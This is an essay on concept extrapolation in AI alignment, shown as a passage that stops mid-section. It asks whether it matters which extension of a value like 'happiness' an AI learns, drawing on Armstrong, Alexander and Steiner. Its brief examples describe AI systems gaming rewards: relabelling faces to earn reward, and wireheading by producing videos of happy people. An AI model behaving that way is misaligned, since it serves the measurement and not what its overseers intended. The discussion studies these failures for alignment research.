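# Whether it matters that a concept can be extended in several ways, if every candidate extension is acceptable

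## How a learned concept comes to have several extensions

People learn most of their concepts from examples, and machine-learning systems learn nearly all of theirs that way. Someone who has learned a concept from ordinary cases can often extend it to unfamiliar ones in more than one way, each fitting the ordinary cases equally well. Does it matter which extension they choose if all of them are acceptable? This question is relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The concepts that alignment researchers would most like to give these systems as goals, such as happiness, seem to allow several extensions.

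In *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagined a child learning what "happy" means. Her father tells her that a millionaire with a loving family must be very happy, and her mother tells her that a prisoner in chronic pain must be very sad. She learns the word from enough examples like these, but they leave open whether happiness is satisfaction with one's life or positive emotion, because the millionaire has both and the prisoner presumably has neither. The two don't always go together. Scandinavian countries lead when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin American countries lead when researchers ask how much positive emotion people feel.

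Alexander assigns each reading of "happiness" to a hypothetical person. Mr. Red leans towards satisfaction with life, and on his scale Finland scores 5 and Costa Rica 4. Ms. Green leans towards positive emotion, and on her scale Costa Rica scores 5 and Finland 4½. Both would answer "obviously" if asked whether Costa Rica is happier than North Korea. Alexander supposes that they might agree on 99.9% of all questions about happiness and never find out that their concepts of it differ slightly.

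The 99.9% figure is hypothetical, but psychologists have found something like the Red and Green situation in ordinary vocabulary. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Each person answered every question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so people were not guessing. The researchers then grouped people who gave similar answers. With up to a hundred people per word, they found between 5 and 13 distinct concepts for each animal word and between 9 and 19 for each politician's name. Participants also estimated how many others would agree with them, and they said about two thirds over most of the range of actual agreement. Presumably none of these people would ever call a whale a finch. Their differences appeared only because the experiment asked for comparisons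 that people rarely make in everyday talk.

### One heir, several, or none

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he describes **model splintering** as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. **Concept extrapolation** means extending the concept past that breakdown. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer Armstrong co-wrote, uses death as its example. People could once define death as the stopping of the heart, because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons.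 The usual definition has since moved to brain death, and it would have to move again if medicine learned to reconstruct brains. According to the primer, nearly every concept outside mathematics refers to a bundle of correlated features, and those features can stop occurring together.

A **candidate extension** is one of several ways to apply a learned concept to new cases while still fitting the cases it was learned from. Mr. Red and Ms. Green hold two candidate extensions of "happiness". Franklin and colleagues ask for the extension that preserves as much of the old meaning as possible. That is sensible advice, but it does not decide between these two, because each preserves a different part. Taken strictly, the definition also admits absurd candidates, such as a "happiness" that means satisfaction with life until some arbitrary date and misery afterwards. Armstrong grants in the AXRP interview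 that the space of possible extrapolations is huge and always growing, but he thinks the useful and acceptable ones do not multiply in the same way.

Concepts vary in how many serious candidate extensions they have. A car painted a new colour is clearly still a car. Armstrong thinks energy also has a clear extension, though he allows that energy in general relativity may be an exception. The concept made sense in a Newtonian universe, and the discovery that the speed of light is the same for every observer overturned that picture. Yet relativistic energy is recognisably a successor to the old concept, because at low speeds its formula reduces to the familiar ½mv², apart from a constant. He suggests that physics has such clear successors because the underlying reality turned out to be simple and the older concepts approximated it, so the extension was already there to find. He also wonders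 whether some of these successions look clean only because physicists discarded the rival candidates. Some old concepts have no successor. The air and fire of Greek physics do not correspond to anything in modern physics, although, as Filan objected, people still agree about which things around them are air.

The everyday concept of temperature, as in "it feels hot today", has been extended directly in two ways, neither of them a mistake. One extension is the physicist's quantity, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy. The other is the felt warmth or cold that neuroscientists study. A metal railing and a wooden bench that have stood outside all night have the same temperature in the physicist's sense, but the railing feels much colder.

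The picture of inheritance fits legal equality less well. People have strong feelings about equality and fairness, but these depend on the situation, and a skilful storyteller can turn them towards almost any conclusion. People made the idea of equality before the law from these feelings, keeping some, dropping others, and permitting a great deal of inequality of other kinds. Armstrong calls the idea both a successful extrapolation and a construction. A society that discarded it and started again from the same feelings might arrive at something quite different and organise itself around that instead.

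### Why more data do not settle it

Even many examples may not identify the right extension. Armstrong's simplest illustration, again from the AXRP interview, uses pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. Pictures of two zeros are labeled "zero" and pictures of two ones are labeled "one". A person sees two features that distinguish the pictures, the top digit and the bottom digit. A closer look reveals hundreds more, such as the upper left curve of the top zero.

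A small count, which is not Armstrong's, gives an idea of how much this leaves open. Suppose that only the top digit and the bottom digit matter. Then there are four kinds of picture: zero over zero, one over one, zero over one, and one over zero. The labels fix the answer for the first two kinds. For each of the mixed kinds the answer could be "zero" or "one", so 2 × 2 = 4 rules fit everything in the training set:

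- go by the top digit;
- go by the bottom digit;
- answer "one" only if both digits are ones;
- answer "one" if either of them is.

If three features always go together, six kinds of picture are left undecided, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the examples. With *k* such features, 2 to the power (2ᵏ − 2) rules fit. Another million pictures of matching digits would not eliminate any of these rules.

Let *F* be the set of functions that a learner could end up with, and let *L*(*f*) be the average error of a function *f* on the kind of data that the learner trains on. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the ε-optimal set as { *f* ∈ *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }, the functions whose error on such data is at most some small number ε. Any two members of the set make nearly identical predictions on data of that kind, so more of it, even with labels, cannot distinguish them. When a misleading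 feature always accompanies the intended one, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call the correct generalization "fundamentally underspecified". Such rival functions have also been found in practice. The search method in *DIVERSE* starts from one trained neural network and looks for variants that match its accuracy but behave differently, and it found several on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs. Because the method searches for these variants deliberately, its results don't show how often ordinary training would produce one rather than another.

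Unlabelled data can show the learner which features vary independently, but not which rule anyone wanted. If the learner sees pictures of a zero over a one and a one over a zero, the difference between top and bottom becomes relevant. If it instead sees pictures in which the left half of a digit has changed and the right half has not, left and right are the features to attend to. Armstrong says that he and his colleagues properly understood this role of unlabelled data only by doing the image work. Lee and colleagues have a formal version, in which two functions count as the same if they agree on every item in the unlabelled set. By this definition, the four rules above count as one while the set contains only matching digits. Adding zero-over-one pictures splits them into two groups, and adding one-over-zero pictures as well makes all four distinct.

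A learner still ends up with some extension. Machine-learning systems tend to favour simple, conspicuous features. The simplest rule need not be the one people had in mind, though one could try to defend this tendency as a form of Occam's razor. Franklin and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green, in which case it will fail on wolves on grass. Similarly, Alexander's child will have an opinion about whether a Finn or a Costa Rican is happier, probably because of some accident in how she started out.

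### Not knowing the answer, and there being no answer

Two different situations can look the same to a learner. Lee and colleagues describe a training set of cows on grass and camels on sand. One function sorts the pictures by animal and another by background, and both are perfect on the training set. The people who collected the pictures know which function is right, and they could convey it by labeling a single picture of a cow in the desert. This is a case of uncertainty, because one extension is right but the training set doesn't determine which.

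Mr. Red and Ms. Green would still disagree if they knew every fact about Finland and Costa Rica. Alexander argues that weighting satisfaction and emotion equally would settle the matter only if both were exactly measurable and exactly equal in importance, and he would hate to have to decide that one line through the data was more objectively correct than another. This looks like indeterminacy, in which no single extension is the right one. Armstrong's example is the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives, which he thinks is undefined for anyone who has not worked it out. In the AXRP interview, he extends the point to human values generally and denies that they have a true essence for an AI to discover.

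A moral realist, who believes that there are facts about what is good, can disagree with Alexander and say that the happiness question has an answer people have not found yet. The problem would then be uncertainty rather than indeterminacy. Alexander concedes that the difficulty exists only for ethical subjectivists like himself.

The right information removes uncertainty but not indeterminacy, where someone still has to choose one of the candidates or strike a compromise among them. A system that asks a person for guidance will get an answer in both situations, but the person who labels the desert cow is reporting something already settled, whereas the person who rules that Finland is happier is partly settling the question. The system has no obvious way to tell which has happened, since in both cases it has only a set of functions that fit the training data equally well.

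### From labels to goals

So far, the concepts have only been used to sort things. A classifier does not affect which pictures it receives, so if one picture in a thousand has mismatched digits, a classifier that goes by the wrong digit will err about once in a thousand pictures. But an agent with a goal acts on the world, so it helps bring about the cases its concept is then applied to.

Armstrong gives a toy example of this too. An AI system receives its reward for pictures of faces. The smiling faces have "happy" written on them and the others have "sad". As long as the word matches the expression, the system can earn its reward without distinguishing them. Then it becomes able to change the writing on the pictures it produces, and it makes unsmiling faces marked "happy", which never appeared in the training data. The system created these new cases itself, whereas the police AI in the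 heart-transplant example encountered cases that medicine had produced.

The 99.9% agreement is less reassuring for the same reason, since it covers only the questions people ordinarily ask about ordinary countries. Alexander's example can be extended by putting Mr. Red and Ms. Green each in charge of a country for fifty years. Mr. Red spends the budget on whatever makes people rate their lives highly, and Ms. Green spends hers on whatever makes them feel good. The two countries may end up unlike any that either of them learned the word from, and their past agreement is poor evidence about whether they will agree on these. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that people need their concepts to extrapolate well because they are using them "as our goals". He adds that what counts as "well" depends on human values. The same difficulty applies to "acceptable".

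Armstrong thinks an AI system need not find the one true extension of human values, as long as it finds one from a family of adequate and survivable extensions. A world built around Mr. Red's happiness and one built around Ms. Green's would then both be good, and getting one rather than the other would do no great harm. Others expect a strong optimizer to seek out exactly the cases where the candidate extensions disagree. This problem is related to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes the measure. Mr. Red's best world could then be a poor one by Ms. Green's standard, and Alexander thinks that, for whole moral systems, the best outcome under one can be an abomination under another.

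## What it means for a candidate extension to be acceptable

"Acceptable" can describe a definition, or it can describe the world that results when someone pursues that definition as a goal. People who say any acceptable extension will do could mean at least four things by "acceptable", and only some of them concern the resulting world.

The least demanding standard is that the candidate **fits familiar cases tolerably well**. A reading of "happiness" passes if it ranks Costa Rica above North Korea. Every candidate extension passes more or less automatically, since fitting the ordinary cases is what made it a candidate. This includes even the absurd reading on which "happiness" means misery after an arbitrary date. Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, uses "acceptable" in much this way in *Goodhart: Endgame*. He says that several accounts of what a person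 wants can all be "acceptable models of the same physical system", meaning that they all fit the facts about the person. We can't yet infer from this what the world would look like if a powerful system acted on one of them.

A candidate may also be acceptable because people would **endorse it on reflection** as a reading of the concept. This test rules out the happiness that turns into misery, which nobody would endorse after a moment's thought, but allows both satisfaction with life and positive emotion. However, people reflect on the cases they can imagine, and someone can sincerely agree that happiness is positive emotion without ever having pictured a society that spends everything on positive emotion. If people had to inspect that society before endorsing the candidate, the test would be much harder to pass, and it would be a test of results. Reflection may also lead to different conclusions.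 The same person might come to favour satisfaction after one series of books and conversations, and emotion after another.

The other two senses are about results. A candidate has **own acceptability** if optimizing it produces a result that is good enough by its own measure. This is easy to achieve, because an optimizer takes the available option with the highest score, so the result falls short only if every available option does. We would learn from a failure that the country is poor or the technology primitive, but very little about the concept. The happiness that turns into misery also has own acceptability, because a miserable world scores very well on a scale that rewards misery.

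**Cross-acceptability** is the demanding sense. A set of candidates is cross-acceptable if optimizing any one of them gives a result that is good enough by every other candidate's measure. Suppose Mr. Red thinks happiness is satisfaction with life and Ms. Green thinks it is positive emotion. Their definitions are cross-acceptable only if each of them would find the country that is best by the other's definition good enough.

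The difference is easy to write down. Let *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ be the candidates, each of which gives every available option a score. Let *x*ᵢ be the option with the highest score on *u*ᵢ, and let *t* be the score that counts as good enough. Then:

- own acceptability means that *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *t* for every *i*;
- cross-acceptability means that *u*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *t* for every *i* and every *j* other than *i*.

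Cross-acceptability implies own acceptability. No option scores higher on *u*ᵢ than *x*ᵢ does, so if *x*ⱼ reaches *t* on that scale, *x*ᵢ must too. With ten candidates, cross-acceptability takes ninety comparisons, and if all of them succeed, the ten comparisons for own acceptability are unnecessary. The remaining question is whether anything implies cross-acceptability.

### Two situations that look alike from inside

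Suppose that every possible country has a score out of 100 for positive emotion and another for life satisfaction, and that 60 is good enough on either scale. (Who gets to set that threshold is a separate dispute.) In each of two situations, A and B, one government maximizes positive emotion and another maximizes life satisfaction.

| Situation | Goal | Emotion | Satisfaction | Good enough by its own measure? | Good enough by the other measure? |
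|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Emotion | 100 | 10 | Yes | No |
| A | Satisfaction | 10 | 100 | Yes | No |
| B | Emotion | 100 | 65 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Satisfaction | 65 | 100 | Yes | Yes |

In situation A, Ms. Green's government leaves people feeling wonderful but thinking their lives are going badly, while Mr. Red's leaves people rating their lives very highly but hardly ever enjoying a day. In situation B, each government gives up something the other would have kept, but neither produces a country the other would call a failure.

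A government that checks only its own measure can't tell which situation it is in, because the measure is 100 in both. Past agreement between the two readings doesn't help, because they could have agreed equally well about ordinary countries in either situation. Endorsement on reflection doesn't help either if people endorsed the readings before anyone had seen these countries. So none of the weaker senses of "acceptable" logically implies cross-acceptability, and situation A is the counterexample. Because the numbers are invented, they aren't evidence of how often real concepts resemble situation A. Someone who expects disaster needs a further premise, and so does someone who thinks that any acceptable extension will do. The latter has to get from the weaker senses to cross-acceptability, perhaps with a premise about how human values work or what the best available options are like.

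Where cross-acceptability holds, the benign view is true almost by definition, because whichever candidate the system ends up with, the result is good enough by all of them. But the list might leave out a candidate that people would have cared about. There may also be ties for the best result. If countries at (100, 10) and (100, 65) are both available, an optimizer of emotion has no reason to prefer the second, so a claim about "the" result of optimizing emotion is ambiguous until something breaks the tie. Finally, some results may be better than others even if all are good enough.

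Mixed cases are also possible. Suppose maximizing emotion leads to (100, 65) while maximizing satisfaction leads to (10, 100). Mr. Red would accept Ms. Green's country, but she wouldn't accept his. The set lacks cross-acceptability, yet one of its candidates would do no harm, so it matters a great deal which one the system learned.

The verdicts also depend on the threshold. Situation B fails if the threshold is 70, and situation A passes if it is 10. But each score only has to reach the threshold on its own scale, so nobody has to decide how many points of satisfaction a point of emotion is worth. Averaging the scores requires that decision and can also hide a failure. A country at (100, 30) averages 65 and would pass, although its people think poorly of their lives.

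### True on every sharpening

Philosophers who study vagueness have a similar test. The word "tall" has no exact boundary, but we could set one at 180 centimetres, 181, or 183. Each of these is an **admissible sharpening** because it counts the clearly tall men as tall and the clearly short men as short. Supervaluationism holds that a sentence containing a vague word is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false. On this view, it is true that a man of two metres is tall, but neither true nor false that a man of 181 centimetres is.

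If we treat the candidate extensions of "happiness" as its sharpenings, the sentence "this country is happy enough" is true of the country at (100, 65) on both sharpenings. It is true of the country at (100, 10) on one sharpening and false on the other, so by this standard it is neither true nor false of that country. It would be plainly false of a country at (5, 5). Failing the cross test therefore means that a result is not clearly acceptable, which does not imply that it is clearly bad.

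The comparison also helps explain why own acceptability can sound so reassuring. The sentence "a country that maximizes happiness will be happy enough" in effect uses the word "happiness" twice, and a supervaluationist sharpens both uses the same way at the same time. If happiness is emotion, the country that maximizes it scores 100 for emotion. If happiness is satisfaction, the country that maximizes it scores 100 for satisfaction. The sentence is therefore true on every sharpening, even in situation A. But a government has to act on one sharpening. Once it has built the country at (100, 10), the goal is fixed and only the verdict can still be sharpened, and if happiness is satisfaction, the verdict is "not happy enough".

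"Some possible country is the happiest" is also true on every sharpening, although in situation A no single country is the happiest on every sharpening. This feature of supervaluationism, which critics have long found odd, fits the predicament here, since everyone can agree that there is a best country to aim for even though no country is the best on every reading.

Adding an admissible sharpening to the list can only make the cross test harder to pass, because it adds another result to check and another scale to check all the results on. If the list included the happiness that turns into misery, hardly anything could pass. We can use endorsement on reflection to decide which candidates belong on the list, even though it guarantees nothing about results. Some cases will still be unclear. For example, having achieved one's ambitions could be a reading of "happiness" or a different thing that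 often comes with it. Two people who agree about every score could therefore disagree about whether a country passes, because one of them counts ambition and the other doesn't.

### What failure means if there are no true values

If one of the candidate extensions is the right one, the country at (100, 10) is either a success or a mistake, and people don't know which. If none of them is, it is harder to say what has gone wrong, because Mr. Red dislikes the country, Ms. Green likes it, and neither is mistaken.

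This kind of failure is usually called Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, connect with optimization that has become "ineffective or harmful". "Harmful" seems to require something that the measure was supposed to serve. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a sequence of five posts ending with *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner uses the name **Absolute Goodhart** for the picture in which humans have some true values *V*, and a system optimizes a proxy *U* that has matched *V* well in the past. Optimization then makes *U* and *V* diverge. For example, a hundred-question test may be a good guide to how much pupils know, but if schools do whatever raises the scores, they will teach the hundred answers and little else. On this picture, a machine that learns human values seems bound to fail, because whatever it learns is another proxy, though a complicated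 one, and it is very unlikely to learn exactly *V*.

Steiner objects that humans have no *V*. They are physical systems, and working out what such a system wants requires choices, such as which atoms belong to the person, what to conclude if she says different things on different days, and how preferences she formed in one setting carry over to another. Different choices yield different values, and he thinks no set of choices is privileged.

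He therefore proposes Relative Goodhart, which replaces the proxy with one model of what people value, and the true values with the other reasonable models, especially the ones that seem obvious when people talk the matter through. Goodhart's law then describes how optimization can drive one model away from the rest. This is very close to a failure of cross-acceptability. The country at (100, 10) has gone wrong because it does badly on a reasonable reading of happiness, even if nothing settles which reading is correct.

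On easy problems the two pictures give the same answer. Steiner uses the story of trainers who rewarded dolphins for each piece of trash they brought out of the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash and tear it into smaller pieces. On any sensible model, the trainers wanted a clean pool, so it makes no difference whether one calls this their true value or the value common to all the models. "Pieces of trash delivered" is not a serious candidate for what they wanted. Situation A is harder because the reading on which the result is good is as respectable as the reading on which it is bad.

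The relative picture is practical because people can compare one model with another even when true values are unknown or don't exist. It also fits Goodhart's original statement of the law, quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, which is that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them to control something. That statement doesn't mention true values. The tendency of satisfaction and positive emotion to occur together is one such regularity, and it can break down whether or not either of them is what happiness really is.

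The comparison is difficult because two models may divide up the world differently, and Steiner admits that nobody yet has a good way to compare preferences across them. He would leave the choice of which models are reasonable to people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about how others should interpret them and settle conflicts among their wishes. But a machine would have to learn these by modelling people too. Steiner acknowledges and accepts this circularity, which creates a risk for any test of acceptability. A system that had learned strange meta-preferences could draw up a strange list of candidates and then pass every comparison on it.

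Steiner's position is hard to place on either side of the dispute. He seems to hold that many sets of values would serve as long as the system stays roughly where they agree. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he says that a machine should aim to land somewhere in "the fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us", which sounds like the view that any acceptable extension will do. Yet he thinks that human preferences break down in the strange states of the universe where the models disagree, and that this is bad, not some indescribable paradise. But as a reader replied under the post, sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies.

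Another reader, commenting on the first post of the sequence, argued that Goodhart's law never depended on true values. Arguments from the law are impossibility results, which are stronger when they concede more to the other side. People making them therefore assume that true values exist and show that optimizing a proxy for them is dangerous even then. The reader thought that without true values the difficulty would remain and would get worse, "or different at the very least". The reader also doubted that Steiner had shown that true values don't exist, since the problems he listed only show that they would be hard to find. Steiner replied that he was mainly criticizing the habit of measuring an AI's performance against one true utility function, and that the big question was how to talk formally about misalignment without such a standard.

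The reader is right that abolishing the target doesn't remove the danger. But I would need a further premise to conclude that the danger is worse, and the more cautious claim that it is different is better.

 

If success means matching one exact set of values, a near miss is a failure. If it means reaching a result that is good enough on every reasonable reading, many results may qualify, or none may. For example, if two candidates rate countries on different scales and 60 is an acceptable score on each, there may be no available country that reaches 60 on both. In that case, losing the single target has made things worse. Whether success is easier or harder without true values depends on how much the candidates' acceptable regions overlap, so Goodhart's law alone does not settle the question.

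### Picking and choosing

In situation B, either result is good enough by both measures, so it seems that we could flip a coin to decide which goal to give the system. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser wrote the classic account of decisions like this, "Picking and Choosing". Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when they take something because they prefer it, and pick when they are indifferent but take something anyway, without a reason for taking that one. A shopper who finds two boxes of cereal equally appealing can flip a coin, and it would be silly to ask her to justify the result.

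Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defended picking in three kinds of case, which Ben-Menahem (2020) sets out in *Changing one's mind*:

- **Cans of pickles.** The cans on the shelf are alike, and the shopper will be no better or worse off whichever she takes.
- **Two doors.** The doors look identical, but only one has a treasure behind it. The difference matters a great deal, and it is still rational to open one at random.
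- **Hotels.** The traveller could find reasons to prefer one hotel, but she saves time and effort by booking one without a detailed comparison.

The benign view is easiest to accept if candidate extensions differ as little as cans of pickles. Situation B is more like the choice between hotels. The countries at (100, 65) and (65, 100) differ by 35 points on each scale, which is a lot to ignore, though nobody ends up below the threshold. The traveller can excuse herself from comparing hotels because it would take up her afternoon. That excuse is weak for anyone who sets a goal that will shape a country for fifty years, since almost any amount of comparison would be little effort relative to the stakes.

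The two doors correspond to uncertainty about which extension is right. Picking a door is rational only because nobody can look behind the doors first. If someone could tell us where the treasure is, it would be sensible to ask them.

Situation A fits none of the three cases. The options are very different, everyone knows how they differ, and further research would not help. There are strong reasons on each side, and nothing determines how to weigh them. In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) lists four ways to proceed when reasons fail to single out an option: picking, randomizing (for example, by tossing a coin), deferring and judging. A coin toss may be a fair way to decide whether Mr. Red or Ms. Green gets the country they want, but it does nothing for the one who loses, and either result can do harm even when there is no reason to prefer the other.

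Ullmann-Margalit herself came to think that large decisions need separate treatment. In *Opting*, a short essay from the mid-1980s, she says that ordinary decision theory applies mainly to middle-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones fall outside it. *Big Decisions* (online since 2017) compares this with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or the universe as a whole. She uses **opting** for big decisions that are transformative, irreversible and made with full awareness, and in which the rejected option continues to matter to the person who rejected it. She treats converting and drifting as separate kinds of big decision. Buying cereal has none of the features of opting, and a shopper who regrets her purchase can buy the other box next week.

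Her first argument, as Ben-Menahem reports it, is that a transformative decision changes the person who will evaluate it. Someone who opts is gambling on how her future self will judge the results, and it is unclear whether her earlier or later standards should count. Own acceptability has a similar weakness. Suppose that Mr. Red's government spends fifty years teaching people to care about satisfaction with life and little else. Its citizens may well approve of the country at (10, 100), but they would be measuring it on the scale that produced it. Their approval would not address the objections of people who, fifty years earlier, also wanted to enjoy their days.

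Her second argument is that reasons always come from within some framework, so nobody can have reasons for choosing the framework itself. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser had already suggested that picking may be central to what makes people who they are. If that is right, flipping a coin is no less rational than deliberating for hours, at least when people choose their most basic commitments.

Ben-Menahem accepts that people often make their biggest decisions without reasons, but she denies that they have to. In her view, people revise their norms roughly as scientists revise theories, when the norms turn out to have consequences they find disagreeable. The opposing argument wrongly treats a person's beliefs and norms as a deductive system, with axioms that nothing inside the system can question. She grants that finding a consequence disagreeable is already a normative judgment. Still,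 if she is right, people can have reasons to prefer one extension of "happiness" to another, and some of those reasons will come from looking at the countries each would produce. Someone who had always thought of happiness as positive emotion might look at the country at (100, 10) and decide that this was not what she meant by the word.

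## The argument that any acceptable extension will do

Someone who thinks that any acceptable extension of human values will do has to explain why a world built for one extension would also be good enough by the others. Stuart Armstrong never sets out such an argument step by step, but his remarks in the AXRP interview and in earlier work supply most of the pieces. Put together, they run like this:

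1. Human values are not fragments of one hidden utility function (a rule that gives every possible world a score), so there is no unique target for an AI system to miss.
2. The possible extensions of human values are endless, but the acceptable ones form a limited family.
3. Members of the family differ mainly in how they weigh the same goods against each other.
4. A wide range of weightings leads to very good worlds.
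5. So an AI system that lands anywhere in the family has done well enough.

The conclusion that any acceptable extension will do follows only if the world each extension produces is very good by the measure of every candidate extension. If each world is very good only by the measure of the extension that produced it, the argument shows only that each extension is acceptable by its own measure.

### No hidden target

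*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the phrase "human values" is notoriously imprecise. AI researchers mostly deal with this by defining values as preferences, an approach they took from rational choice theory and often adopt without saying so when they speak of "reward" or "utility". This makes it natural to suppose that each person has a utility function and that the AI system's job is to find it.

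Armstrong also wants a utility function, but he does not claim that the finished function was in the person's head all along. In 2019 he published a research agenda for building one out of a person's partial preferences, which are the pieces of preference scattered through that person's mental models of the world. He wants a utility function because he expects other kinds of goal to drift over time, possibly in directions nobody can control. The Future of Life Institute, in its notes to a podcast with him, describes the intended product as an "adequate" utility function, and more than one could presumably count as adequate.

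Many philosophers would have people refine their values until they reach reflective equilibrium, where their preferences no longer conflict with their preferences about what to prefer. Armstrong distrusts this method, noting that someone with completely flat preferences would reach equilibrium easily. If many people with very different values all arrived at the same simple equilibrium, he would suspect that the method had discarded most of their original values. Someone who believed in a hidden target would take the same convergence as a sign of having found it.

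Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that if human values had a true essence, alignment would have to be possible in theory, though people might still fail at it in practice. Without one, no theory guarantees success or failure, so he turns to history. The men who declared it self-evident that "all men are created equal" did not have votes for women in mind, yet he sees a fairly straight line from their sentence to the suffragettes. He thinks such extensions, in physics and in morality, have tended not to be disastrous. But people extended that sentence over more than a century, with opponents arguing back at every stage, so this history is only modest evidence about a system that extends a value once and then acts on it with great power.

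Another argument for the first premise does not depend on whether true values exist. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that human values occupy a region rather than a point, because people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection. Even one person's reflection can end in different places, so a slightly misaligned AI system could have the same values as some version of that person. The argument works even if everyone has perfectly definite values, as long as those values differ between people.

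However, Grace claims only that a future shaped by an AI system with values in this region would be no worse, in expectation, than one shaped by other people. This is reassuring if one expects other people's ideal worlds to be decent, but not if one expects them to be nearly worthless. As Grace says, though, someone with the latter view has more general problems to worry about than AI.

### Values that flip for no reason

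Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, pressed Armstrong on how a system could use only the acceptable extensions. His example was the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions that grows longer almost every day. Suppose Filan has always wanted a high bank balance. This preference could be extended so that he always wants it high, or so that he wants it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length and low from then on. Both extensions fit everything he has ever said or done. There will always be more such extensions, because something in the world is always reaching a value it has never had before.

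Armstrong compared sudden reversals in values to "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for a puzzle about prediction. An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet nobody expects emeralds dug up after the date to be blue, and Armstrong thinks people can ignore such reversals for the same reason. If there were evidence for a reversal, for example if Filan had talked about cashing out on a particular day or had come to think that Bitcoin was evil, a system should take it seriously.

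Filan asked how anyone would program this. One of Armstrong's answers was that a rule with a reversal is more complex, so a learner that favours simple rules will give it less weight. To illustrate with numbers that are not Armstrong's, suppose that the learner halves a rule's weight for every extra bit needed to state it, that "and then reverse" takes 10 bits, and that picking out one of about a million blockchain lengths takes another 20. Each reversing rule then gets 2⁻³⁰ of the plain rule's weight, or about a billionth. There are about a million of them, so together they get about 2⁻¹⁰, or a thousandth. A learner that adopts the simplest rule will therefore never adopt a reversal, but one that picks a rule at random, in proportion to its weight, has about one chance in a thousand of ending up with values that reverse at some point.

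Armstrong says he is not counting on complexity to save us. A rule's complexity also depends on the language used to state it, as Goodman noticed. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date and green after it, the reverse of "grue". In a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "green" needs the long definition with a date in it.

Armstrong next suggested that odd extensions would cancel out. For every candidate on which people suddenly value the opposite of what they valued before, there is another on which they suddenly value the same thing twice as much. Filan objected that if half the weight goes to valuing human happiness tomorrow at +1 and half to valuing it at −1, the average is zero, and the system gives happiness no value. Armstrong replied that a reversal and a doubling are both departures from a steady value, and that the departures cancel. But −1 and +2 average to ½, and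 it would take a +3 to balance the −1 around the steady value of +1. A larger problem is that someone must already have decided that +1 is the centre. If the centre is zero, +1 and −1 are the departures, and they also cancel.

Armstrong's remaining answers draw on information about people. One is that no other part of human value reverses for no reason, so it would be surprising if just one did. Another is that most people, if asked whether they wanted their values to reverse when the blockchain got longer, would say no. These answers are better, but they also rely on an assumption. Armstrong accepts that nobody can derive values from observations without first assuming something about how people's statements bear on what they value. He expects programmers to make many such assumptions without noticing. For example, a filter that marks lists as likely clickbait looks purely technical, but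 "clickbait" means material that attracts attention people would be better off giving to something else.

So the reply assumes a prior standard of naturalness, and Armstrong more or less says so when he remarks that human judgment is very clear about which changes are irrelevant. This is not much of a problem, because anyone who predicts anything makes a similar assumption, including a pessimist who predicts that a powerful AI system will do harm. The reply has two other weaknesses. When Goodman's date arrives, people can look at a new emerald and see what colour it is, but they can check whether a value has been extended correctly only against the judgment of whoever is around at the time. And a standard that excludes arbitrary extensions will still admit bad ones if they are natural enough.

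Armstrong himself gives the example of an AI system trained on videos of happy people, which might conclude that its goal is to fill the universe with such videos. This extension fits the training data perfectly and contains no strange dates or reversals. It is a form of **wireheading**, in which a system takes control of how its reward is measured and neglects whatever the measurement was supposed to track. Armstrong believes, though he has not proved it, that "actual happy humans" ranks close behind as an explanation, and that it is much easier to find than a rule connecting the videos to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He thinks most of the problem is solved once the system has narrowed the candidates to videos and real people. He also hopes that someone will find a formula that identifies wireheading without specifying much about values, and he puts the odds of this at 40%.

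The second premise is therefore partly a prediction. Common sense about what is relevant removes the reversals from the family, but removing the videos requires a further test that nobody has written yet. Even with that test, the size of a family is a poor guide to whether each member's results would be acceptable by the others' standards. Mr. Red's and Ms. Green's readings of happiness form a family of only two, yet a world built to satisfy one reading could still be miserable by the other.

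### How much the weights matter

Armstrong bases his expectation that the members will be compatible on examples of trade-offs. Even if the Mona Lisa has no definite value measured in human lives, he thinks most of the exchange rates people might settle on would leave a world with both art and people. Similarly, he says that nobody knows the exact balance between liberty and the absence of pain "across the cosmos", but that a vast number of different balances would result in very good worlds.

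In the second example, let *L* be a world's score for liberty and *P* its score for freedom from pain, both out of 100. A candidate that gives liberty the weight *w* scores the world at *wL* + (1 − *w*)*P*. For any *w* between 0 and 1, more liberty and less pain each raise the world's score. The candidates differ only in how much liberty is worth giving up for a given reduction in pain.

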